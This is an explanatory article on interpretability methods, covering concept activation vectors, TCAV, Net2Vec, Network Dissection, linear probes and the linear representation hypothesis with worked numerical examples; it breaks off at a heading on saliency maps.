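# Concept activation vectors in image models and steering vectors in language models

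## What is a concept direction in a neural network?

A concept direction is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that researchers take to represent a human concept, such as "striped" or "honest", inside a neural network. Because the vector is in the same space as the network's internal signals, a researcher can compare it with them to check whether the concept is present, or add it to them to push the network towards the concept. Vision researchers built and tested such vectors in image classifiers around 2018. Since about 2023, researchers have used similar vectors to detect concepts in language models and to change what the models write.

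### Units, layers and activations

A neural network is a calculation split into layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list. Each number in the new list is the output of one unit, or "neuron". A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The list a layer produces for a given input is the layer's activation. If the layer has two units, its activation is a point on a graph with one axis per unit. If it has 2,000 units, its activation is a point in a space with 2,000 axes, where the same arithmetic works.

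An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a score for each of its classes, such as "zebra". In a convolutional network, the classic design, the units are filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies at every position of the image. Each filter produces a grid of responses, which are high where its pattern occurs. The last block of ResNet-50, for example, outputs 2,048 grids of 7 by 7, or 100,352 numbers. Turning these grids into one vector per image requires a choice about how to handle the positions. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) joined all the numbers into one long vector. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) pooled each ResNet-50 grid into a single number, which keeps information about how strongly each filter responded but discards where it responded.

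Transformer language models work on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model starts with a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A fifty-token prompt has fifty such vectors at every layer, so here too a researcher has to choose which positions to use.

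Layers communicate by adding vectors to the residual stream, so a researcher who adds a vector from outside is using the same operation. The stream's individual axes have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. In convolutional layers, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with single units. Looking for a single "stripe unit" is therefore a reasonable first try in an image classifier, but it makes little sense in a residual stream, where one has to look for directions from the start.

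### Measuring with a direction

In a layer with two units, a concept vector might be v = (4, 3) and an image's activation a = (3, 4). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, by Pythagoras. The projection of a onto v is the dot product divided by the length of v, 24 / 5 = 4.8, and it measures how far the activation extends in the direction of v. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, 24 / 25 = 0.96, and depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An activation twice as long, (6, 8), has twice the projection and the same cosine similarity. The activation (−3, 4) has a dot product of zero with v, so by either measure it contains none of the concept.

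A linear classifier computes w · a + b, where w is its weight vector, a is the activation and b is a constant, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. With w = (4, 3) and b = −12, the first image scores 12 ("striped") and the activation (−3, 4) scores −12 ("not striped"). The boundary between the two outputs is a straight line perpendicular to w, so a step in the direction of w raises the score more than any other step of the same size.

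Training such a classifier means choosing w and b so that it sorts labelled examples correctly. The concept activation vector (CAV) that Kim and colleagues introduced is the w of a classifier that separates activations of inputs with the concept from activations of inputs without it. Researchers generally call a linear classifier on activations a linear probe. A cruder method, the difference of means, uses no classifier and subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones.

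### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions. Evidence for the hypothesis predates its name.

The earliest examples come from word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model learns for each word in its vocabulary. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation such as male/female corresponds to a roughly constant offset, so that King − Man + Woman lands very close to Queen. Using these vectors, they correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reached 61% on that set with a simpler network. To complete "big is to biggest as small is to …", they computed biggest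 − big + small and took the nearest word by cosine, excluding the words in the question. This exclusion makes the test easier, since "small" can never be returned as the answer. The regularity also varies between tests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one well-known set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on analogy tests of this form but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

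Researchers used to interpret a unit in an image network by looking at the images that activated it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions, ranking images by the dot product of their activations with a random vector. For both handwritten digits and photographs, the top images shared visible traits, just as they did for single units. They suggested that the meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units", so a concept need not belong to a single unit. But if a random vector also yields images that seem to belong together, such images are poor evidence that a vector represents anything. The researchers also judged the shared traits by eye. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a later finding that unit directions match meaningful concepts more closely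 than random directions do.

Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer of a finished network to predict the image's class, without changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last. No layer can contain more information about the class than the pixels do, so the error falls because later layers represent that information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

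There are two reasons for caution about this. First, the probes predicted the same classes that the network was trained to predict, which is easier than predicting a concept like "striped" that it was not trained to recognize. Second, a probe can evidently succeed on an arrangement that the network never learned. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network with random weights, passing the images through the layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

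Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stated the hypothesis in the form that made the term popular. If several concepts are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a fixed vector for one concept. The strengths can depend on the input in any way, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths. Their main reason for expecting this is that a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a concept stored this way in a single step.

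A layer can represent more concepts than it has units because a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and found it in small networks they trained when each concept was rare enough. Superposition causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, the readings for others move away from zero.

Because of interference, the best vector for reading a concept can differ from the vector the network uses to store it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two concepts, cat and happy. For a numerical example, suppose a network adds (1, 0) for each unit of cat and (1, 1) for each unit of happy. A text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 then has the activation (5, 3).

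- The dot product with cat's own vector is 5, which is too high, because happy leaks in.
- The vector (1, −1), at right angles to happy's, gives 5 − 3 = 2, which is correct.
- Adding (1, −1) to the activation gives (6, 2), which corresponds to cat at 4 and happy at 2. The text has become more cat-like and less happy.
- Adding (1, 0) raises cat to 3 and leaves happy alone.

A good classifier tends to find (1, −1). A difference of means finds (1, 0) if the cat examples and the others are equally happy on average. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same distinction in general terms in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A difference of means is a displacement in activation space, while a probe's weights are a rule for measuring displacements. These are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Doubling the scale of an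 axis doubles the displacement's entry on that axis and halves the probe's.

The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks store all their concepts as directions, and the weak version is that they store some of them this way. The strong version has clear counterexamples. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models place the days of the week in order around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and that two of the models use the circle for calculations such as "two days after Monday".

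Later work suggests that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring, rather than points on a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reach this conclusion in *Spokes, not a Ring*, after looking for anything represented between the days in Llama-3.1-8B. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Pushing the activation around the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted.

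Many cases support the weak version, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that to make a testable claim, researchers have to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data. Their best example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece" against "white piece" were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The board and the model were the same, so whether the concept looked linear depended on how the researcher had defined it.

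### Four claims about one vector

Someone who publishes a vector labelled "honest" may be claiming any of four things:

1. Readability: the vector separates activations of inputs that show the concept from activations of inputs that do not.
2. Specificity: the vector represents that concept and no other.
3. Use: the network relies on this direction when it computes its output.
4. Steering: adding the vector to the activations changes the network's behaviour in the way the label promises.

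Readability is the easiest to test, because it only requires measuring accuracy on fresh examples, but a good score is weak evidence for the rest. In the cat example, suppose the cat texts are one degree more cat-like than the others and also, by accident, one degree happier. The difference of means is then (2, 1), a blend of both concepts, and it will sort those texts very well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same risk in real models, where a vector estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up other factors that occur alongside a concept, even when the model does store that concept as a direction.

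Lee and colleagues distinguish how a representation forms (from input to activation) from how the model uses it (from activation to output). A probe gives information only about the first, so learning how the model uses a representation requires intervening on the activations and observing how the output changes.

Being able to read a concept from a network's activations also doesn't guarantee being able to steer it. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this point for image models, where a classifier can separate a concept's values even when no consistent direction changes them. A vector can also steer the network without being one the network normally uses. A large enough push can move the activation to places that no ordinary input reaches, such as the gaps between the activations for different weekdays, and the network's behavior there may reveal little about how it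 handles ordinary inputs.

The main steps from word vectors to the present:

| Year | Development |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Mikolov and colleagues report arithmetic on word vectors; Szegedy and colleagues find that random directions in image networks look as meaningful as single units |
| 2016 | Alain and Bengio introduce linear probes |
| 2017–18 | Net2Vec looks for concepts in combinations of filters; Kim and colleagues introduce CAVs and TCAV, a test of whether a classifier's output depends on a concept |
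| 2022 | Elhage and colleagues popularise the linear representation hypothesis |
| 2023 | Several groups steer language models by adding concept directions to their activations |
| 2024 | Engels and colleagues show that some concepts need more than one dimension |
| 2025 | 447 new papers use the term "linear representation hypothesis", up from 11 in 2023, by the count of Lee and colleagues |
| 2026 | Garg and colleagues and Yao and colleagues separate the vector that stores a concept from the vector that reads it; Gupta and colleagues find seven separate states in the weekday circle |

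## Are concepts in image classifiers stored in single units or in combinations?

Image classifiers store concepts mostly in combinations of units, although single filters match human concepts much more often than random directions do. Most of the evidence comes from Network Dissection, which scores one filter at a time, and Net2Vec, which learns how to combine filters. Both projects used the same labelled images.

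### Scoring one filter at a time

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, scenes, objects and parts of objects. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply only to the whole image.

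To score a filter, the researchers ran the Broden images through the network and recorded the filter's grid of responses to each one. They set a threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's responses, across all images and positions, exceeded. Then they enlarged each grid to the size of its image and marked the areas above the threshold. If the filter detects dogs, the marked areas should match the pixels labelled "dog".

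Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the mark and the label agree. It is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose a dog covers 20 squares of an image and the filter marks 10 squares, 6 of them on the dog. The IoU is 6 / (20 + 10 − 6) = 0.25. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. Bau and colleagues added up the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing, so missed dogs lower the score. If a second image has a dog of 30 squares and the filter marks nothing, the IoU over both images is 6 / (24 + 30) ≈ 0.11. They called a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, a low threshold, and gave each filter only its best-scoring label.

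They then had human raters check the labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, which had been trained to recognise places. Raters looked at 15 highlighted images per filter and decided whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted 37%, compared with 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early filters respond to. These figures cover only the filters that people had found interpretable, 194 of 256 in the last layer and 57 of 96 in the first.

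Szegedy and colleagues had judged by eye that random directions were as meaningful as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this with their score. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, which replaces each filter with a random mixture of all 256. The number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. So the match between filters and concepts is a real property of the trained network, but it isn't necessary for classifying well, because the next layer could undo the rotation.

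The rotation test compares single filters only with random mixtures, so it doesn't show whether they would score higher than well-chosen combinations. The score also depends on Broden. A filter that responds to something without a Broden label scores badly, and changing the image set can change a filter's label.

### Learning the combination

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) starts from the argument that a layer must represent at least some concepts by combinations of filters, because it has far fewer filters than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. For example, AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 filters, while the Broden dataset has 1,197 concepts.

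This argument assumes that the network represents that many concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that filters responding to several concepts don't show that a layer has run out of room. If a two-unit layer stores one concept as (4, 3) and another as (−3, 4), both units respond to both concepts, but the two vectors are at right angles, so the layer has room for both.

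Fong and Vedaldi kept the network fixed and, for each concept, trained one weight per filter. Their first task was segmentation, which means marking the pixels that show the concept. The prediction at each position is

M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ(x) is the response of filter k to image x at that position, and Tₖ is the filter's 0.5% threshold from Network Dissection. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the response exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so each filter contributes either its whole weight or nothing. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a value above ½ means that the concept is present at that position.

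Suppose filters A, B and C have weights of 2, 1 and −1.5 for "dog". Where only A and C exceed their thresholds, the weights sum to 0.5 and σ gives 0.62, so the prediction is "dog". Where only B and C do, the sum is −0.5 and σ gives 0.38, so the prediction is "not dog". Using a single filter is the same as setting its weight to 1 and the others to 0.

The other task was classification, which asks only whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. For this they averaged each filter's raw responses over all positions and computed

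f(x; w, b) = σ( b + Σₖ wₖ · āₖ(x) )

where āₖ(x) is the average for filter k and b is a constant. This is a linear probe. Neither task involves the network's own predictions, so Net2Vec tests whether a concept is readable and not whether the network uses it.

### How often combinations win

The main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object. Fong and Vedaldi tested segmentation on the 682 concepts that had pixel labels and classification on 1,189 concepts. The table shows, for each convolutional layer, the share of concepts for which the learned combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter.

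| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Some of the gains were large. For colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single filters.

Combinations usually win, as expected, since a single filter is a special case of a combination. The losses are weak evidence that some concepts belong to one filter, because training could in principle have found that filter and ignored the rest. Fong and Vedaldi traced the losses to training problems. In segmentation, most of the losing concepts were objects filling about 1% of the image. The grid in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so such an object covers fewer than two of them, which helps explain why the share falls to 75.7%. In classification, the problem was too few examples. Of the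 133 losing concepts in the last layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training images.

The segmentation test also puts single filters at somewhat of a disadvantage. A filter marks only 0.5% of positions, so if a colour covers 10% of pixels, even an ideal filter can't have an IoU above 0.05. A combination can use the positions marked by many filters, which may explain part of the gain on colours. But the classification test has no such threshold, and combinations did about as well there.

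Fong and Vedaldi found that most kinds of concept needed more than one filter but far fewer than all 256 in the last convolutional layer. They kept only the filters with the largest weights for a concept, retrained those weights, and looked for the number of filters at which average performance stopped improving. For segmentation in that layer, this was 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classification, it was about 15 for scenes and up to about 50 for most other types. Filters that did well alone also tended to get large weights, with a significant correlation for 82% of the segmented concepts in that layer, so a label that ties a concept to one filter is usually incomplete rather than wrong.

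The advantage of combinations has held up in newer networks. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, compared the methods on six of them, including transformers, using 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals. In the last layer they tested, the average IoU was:

- 0.48 to 0.59 for Net2Vec with all filters, depending on the network
- 0.23 to 0.32 for Net2Vec with only the 16 largest weights
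- 0.19 to 0.23 for the best single filter

Mikriukov and colleagues marked every position with a value above zero instead of the top 0.5%, so the 0.5% threshold can't explain this gap. Their rule may let a single filter mark too many positions, though. Sixteen filters were not enough here, but the researchers set the other weights to zero without retraining the remaining 16, which probably makes the small combinations look worse than they would under Fong and Vedaldi's procedure.

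### Filters that respond to several concepts

If a concept usually needs several filters, a filter may also be used for several concepts. To test this, Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each filter was the best one for. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, whereas an even spread would give each filter about 11. In the later layers, a sizeable share of the filters were never the best for any concept.

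This count overstates the sharing, because the best filter for a concept can still match it very poorly. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, list one first-layer filter as the best for 25 concepts, with IoUs from 0.25 for "aquarium" down to 0.0000 for "wave".

Better evidence comes from 13 filters in the last convolutional layer that scored above 0.15 for more than one concept, on both training and validation images. One scored 0.21 for "horse" and "sheep" and 0.20 for "cow", and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals. Another responded to bicycles, steering wheels and labyrinths, apparently because of their circular patterns. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such filters may each detect one coherent thing that has no obvious name. If so, whether a filter counts as "shared" depends partly on which labels the dataset uses.

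### The weights as concept directions

The weights for a concept form a vector with one entry per filter, which makes them a concept direction. Fong and Vedaldi treated these vectors like word vectors. They scaled each to length 1 and used cosine similarity to find its nearest neighbours among the other concepts:

| Concept | Nearest in segmentation | Nearest in classification |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat (0.81), horse (0.73), muzzle (0.73) | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65), tail (0.52) |
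| House | building (0.77), henhouse (0.62), balcony (0.56) | path (0.56), dacha (0.54), hovel (0.54) |
| Wheel | bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66), carriage (0.54) | headlight (0.66), car (0.53), bicycle (0.52) |

They also added and subtracted concept vectors, as is often done with word vectors. With the segmentation weights, grass + blue − green came closest to "sky", and tree − wood came closest to "plant" and "flower".

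These results are suggestive but weak. The cosine similarity between grass + blue − green and "sky" was only 0.17. In a space with 256 axes, the closest of 682 random vectors would typically reach about 0.19, so a similarity of 0.17 is not strong evidence by itself. The evidence is that the nearest concept was a sensible one, but Fong and Vedaldi show only four such sums and give no success rate. For one of the four, person − torso, the nearest concepts were "foot" and "hand", but the next was "grass".

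The difference between the two columns of the table is more important. The network, layer and concept are the same in both, but "dog" is close to other animals in one and to parts of a dog in the other. A classification vector only has to indicate whether a picture contains a dog, so anything that tends to appear with dogs is useful, whereas a segmentation vector has to separate the dog from the rest of the picture. In the supplement, the classification vectors also grouped animals by setting, with indoor animals (cats and dogs) apart from outdoor ones (sheep, cows and horses).

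The direction found for a concept such as "dog" therefore depends on the task used to find it, and two researchers can get different vectors for the same concept without either having made a mistake. Fong and Vedaldi's comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because their two methods also process the activations differently (one thresholds them and the other averages them).

A concept vector depends on the training examples as well as the task, and even vectors trained for segmentation pick up some of an object's surroundings. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Averaged over seven networks, the IoU of Net2Vec's "cat" vectors was 8% higher on indoor scenes than on arbitrary backgrounds, while that of the "cow" vectors was 19% lower. Training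 on random backgrounds instead produced considerably different vectors.

### Strongest examples and straight lines

Fong and Vedaldi object to illustrating a filter with the images that activate it most, because this favours easy cases and reveals little about how the filter usually behaves. The best single filter for a concept often had an IoU of zero on images that contained the concept, because no response passed the threshold. When images were ranked by how strongly they activated the best "train" filter, the first one containing a train was 27th.

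They propose showing examples from every tenth of the score range, excluding zeros. When they did this for "dog" and "airplane", the learned combinations marked sensible areas even near the bottom of the range, while the single filters did so only near the top. Choosing filters at random is another way to avoid flattering examples. In a small pilot, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random directions from a sparse dictionary, which is learned without concept labels. An automated rater found the neurons substantially less interpretable than the directions.

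Fong and Vedaldi also note that their approach is "limited by its linear nature". Net2Vec can only detect concepts that a weighted sum of unit activations can express, so a low score doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. Schwalbe and colleagues explain why allowing any classifier wouldn't solve this. A powerful enough classifier could find a dog in the raw pixels, so we would learn nothing about the network from its success.

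A single linear vector can represent a concept fairly well and still hide differences within it. Mikriukov and colleagues trained a separate vector for each image and grouped similar vectors. In two object-detection networks, the vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. A single "car" vector averages these clusters together.

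## How does TCAV test whether an image classifier relies on a concept?

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how a classifier's score for a class would change if an image's activation moved slightly in the direction of a concept. If a small step towards "striped" would raise the "zebra" score for almost every zebra image, Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on stripes to recognise zebras. Unlike Net2Vec, TCAV involves the network's predictions, so it tests whether the network uses the concept.

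### Finding the vector

To test for stripes, a user first collects a concept set, with striped images as positive examples and usually random images as negative examples. The network's training data doesn't have to be labeled for stripes, and the concept images can come from any source. Kim and colleagues took theirs from Broden, other public collections and an image search engine.

The user then picks a layer, runs both groups of images through the network up to that layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the decision boundary and points towards the striped images. The user could instead use the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The classifier rarely separates the groups perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues,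 2024) puts its typical accuracy at 80–95%.

Each CAV belongs to a single layer, and some layers work better than others for a given concept. When Kim and colleagues tested the linear classifiers that define the CAVs on held-out images, accuracy for colours was high at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers.

### The sensitivity of one image

The next step uses images of the class, such as zebras. For each image x, Kim and colleagues compute

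S(x) = lim(ε→0) [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the image's activation at the chosen layer, v is the CAV and ε is the step size. The function h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the logit for "zebra", which is the raw score that the network later converts into a probability.

S(x) is a directional derivative, the slope of the zebra score in the direction of the concept. It can be computed from the gradient ∇h(f(x)) without actually taking a step along v. The gradient has one entry per unit, which is the rate at which the zebra score rises as that unit's activation increases. Neural network training software already computes gradients, and the dot product of this gradient with v gives the slope.

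The slope only describes the effect of a tiny step along v. If a photograph's stripes are already so clear that more would add nothing, the slope can be close to zero even though the network would fail without them. A step along v can also change more than one concept, as in the earlier cat example.

### From slopes to a score

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive slope:

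TCAV score = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

where X is the set of images of the class and the bars mean "number of". Suppose a layer has two units, the CAV for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra images:

| Gradient of the zebra score | Dot product with v | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 | yes |
| (0, −1) | 0 − 0.8 | −0.8 | no |
| (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 | yes |
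| (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 | 1.0 | yes |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |

Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8.

The score does not measure the size of a concept's effect. A score of 0.8 means only that a step toward the concept would raise the zebra score for four images in five, however slightly. If the four positive sensitivities were 0.001 each, the score would still be 0.8, even though a step would now lower the zebra score on average. Been Kim, the method's lead author, was therefore speaking loosely when she described the score in Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019) as the amount by which a concept raises the probability of a prediction. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the concept may have no consistent effect on any image, or it may strongly raise the zebra score for half of them and strongly lower it for the other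 half.

Counting signs also means that a small change in the CAV can make the score jump. Different random images might have produced the CAV (0.4, 0.92), about 13 degrees from the first CAV. The last image's sensitivity would then be −0.06 instead of 0.2, and the score would drop from 0.8 to 0.6.

Adding more data doesn't necessarily make the TCAV score more stable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) showed that the variance of a CAV falls in inverse proportion to the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples cut it to about a tenth. In their experiments on images, tables and text, however, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off almost at once. They explain that when an image's slope is near zero, its sign keeps changing even when the vector hardly moves.

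*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing each image's yes-or-no score with a gradual one, Φ(αS), where S is the image's sensitivity. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero, and α sets how steeply it rises. With α = 1, the five zebra images score 0.73, 0.21, 0.98, 0.84 and 0.58, which average 0.67. The image with a sensitivity of 0.2 scores 0.58, only slightly above the undecided value of ½. As α grows, the average approaches the original 0.8.

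The sign rule has its most extreme effect at the end of a network, where only a linear step remains between the chosen layer and the class score. The gradient is then the same for every image, so all the signs agree and a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a standard software version of TCAV on skin cancer classifiers in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, and 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

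### Repeated runs and the test against chance

Any vector yields a TCAV score, including one trained to separate two sets of random images. To guard against chance results, Kim and colleagues train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with the same positive examples and a new set of random images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't.

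We would expect a meaningless vector to score 0.5, because it is as likely to point in a direction that raises the class output as in one that lowers it. Some researchers measure this baseline instead of assuming it. Nicolson and colleagues, for example, train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of random CAVs, whose mean is often very close to 0.5.

The test catches errors, so a high score means little without it. For example, in one layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the test rejected the CAVs from that layer. In all the layers that passed, "striped" was the most important concept.

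Researchers disagree about how to use a limited supply of random images. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of images each, because the variance of the average falls as the number of runs grows. Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the images makes each CAV noisier. Under their statistical model, one CAV trained on all the images, combined with gradual votes, can match the expected average of the separate runs with no more variance.

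A concept can pass the test without being important, because the user chooses the number of runs, and with enough of them even a trivial effect becomes significant. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 500 runs the t-statistic is 0.02 / (0.1 / √500) ≈ 4.5, far above the usual cut-off of about 2. With 30 runs it is 1.1, so the same concept fails.

A more serious gap is that the test doesn't check what the vector encodes. The random images change from run to run, but the positive examples stay the same. If most of the striped images also showed grass, all 500 CAVs would partly encode grass, and their scores could still differ consistently from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues point out that naming a CAV after its concept set assumes the name completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019)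 likewise treats confounded concepts, which tend to occur together, as a limitation of methods like TCAV.

The TCAV test supports only the claim that something distinguishing the positive examples from random images consistently affects the class score. In the slides for their conference talk, Kim and colleagues make the stronger claim that TCAV measures a concept's importance "if and only if your network learned about it".

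### Comparing related concepts

Random images are poor negative examples for concepts that resemble each other. CAVs for "brown hair" and "black hair", each trained against random images, may both mostly separate hair from everything else. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced relative CAVs, which use images of the similar concepts as negative examples. A relative CAV for "striped", for example, can use dotted and zigzagged images as negatives.

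The resulting vector points towards stripes and away from the alternatives. A positive slope means the zebra score rises as the activation becomes more striped and less dotted or zigzagged. This gives a sharper comparison, but the user can't tell from the score how much of the effect comes from adding stripes rather than removing dots.

### Do the vectors and scores look right?

To check what their vectors represented, Kim and colleagues sorted images by the cosine similarity between each image's activation and the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, like those on suits and ties. They also sorted pictures of corgis by "porous" and pictures of doctors by "lab coat".

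Sorting images is an easy way to spot a vector that has picked up something unexpected, such as the clothing that the CEO vector evidently includes. But it is weak evidence of what a vector represents, because people judge the results by eye, and even a random direction can yield images that seem to belong together.

The scores mostly matched common sense. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs on GoogLeNet and a later classifier, Inception V3, and found that red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For "dumbbell", the most important concept they tried was "arms", which they defined with only 30 pictures. This agreed with earlier work in which images generated to activate a dumbbell unit contained an arm holding the weight.

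Some results pointed to bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and ping-pong balls were linked to one racial group, which other researchers had already noticed. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers near the output, while textures such as stripes had a stronger effect in earlier layers.

These findings are plausible, but no one had independently established what the two networks relied on. A method that only reproduced associations in the concept images might have given many of the same results.

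### The captioned images

To check TCAV against an approximately known answer, Kim and colleagues built a dataset that let them influence what a network learned. It had three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber), and each image had a one-word caption at the bottom. A network could therefore classify an image by its content, its caption or both.

The experiment used four networks, each trained with a different level of caption noise. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". With 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, which made captions a less reliable guide to what the picture showed.

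The researchers estimated what each network had learned to use by measuring its accuracy on images without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been able to use the image content. They then trained one set of CAVs on images of each class and another on captions, with all the other pixels shuffled. Finally, they compared the TCAV scores with the accuracies.

The TCAV scores agreed well with the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, the networks did well without captions at every noise level, and the image concept always had a higher TCAV score than the caption concept. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the image concept's TCAV score both increased as the training captions became noisier.

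This is the strongest evidence in the original paper, because the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, but it has three weaknesses:

- It is small. The reported comparison covers two classes in four networks, and Kim and colleagues judged the match from graphs. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, note that the experiment had no quantitative metric.
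- The ground truth is approximate. Accuracy without captions shows whether a network can manage without them. A network that has learned both cues could pass this test and still rely mainly on the caption whenever there is one.
- The two concepts are easy to tell apart. A printed word and a photographed cab have little in common, so the experiment says little about concepts that overlap, such as stripes and zigzags.

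Yang and Kim addressed the first weakness with a larger benchmark. They pasted dogs into photographs of places and trained ten scene classifiers on them. The first classifier was trained with dogs in one of the ten scene classes, the second with dogs in two, and so on. The bamboo forest images always had a dog. When no other class had one, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class had one, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%, since the dog no longer helped to identify the scene. TCAV followed these drops most closely of the methods they compared.

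Been Kim worked on both studies, and later independent checks have been less favourable. In the skin cancer study, for example, TCAV identified in 11 of 16 cases the concept that a classifier had been built to detect.

### The comparison with saliency maps

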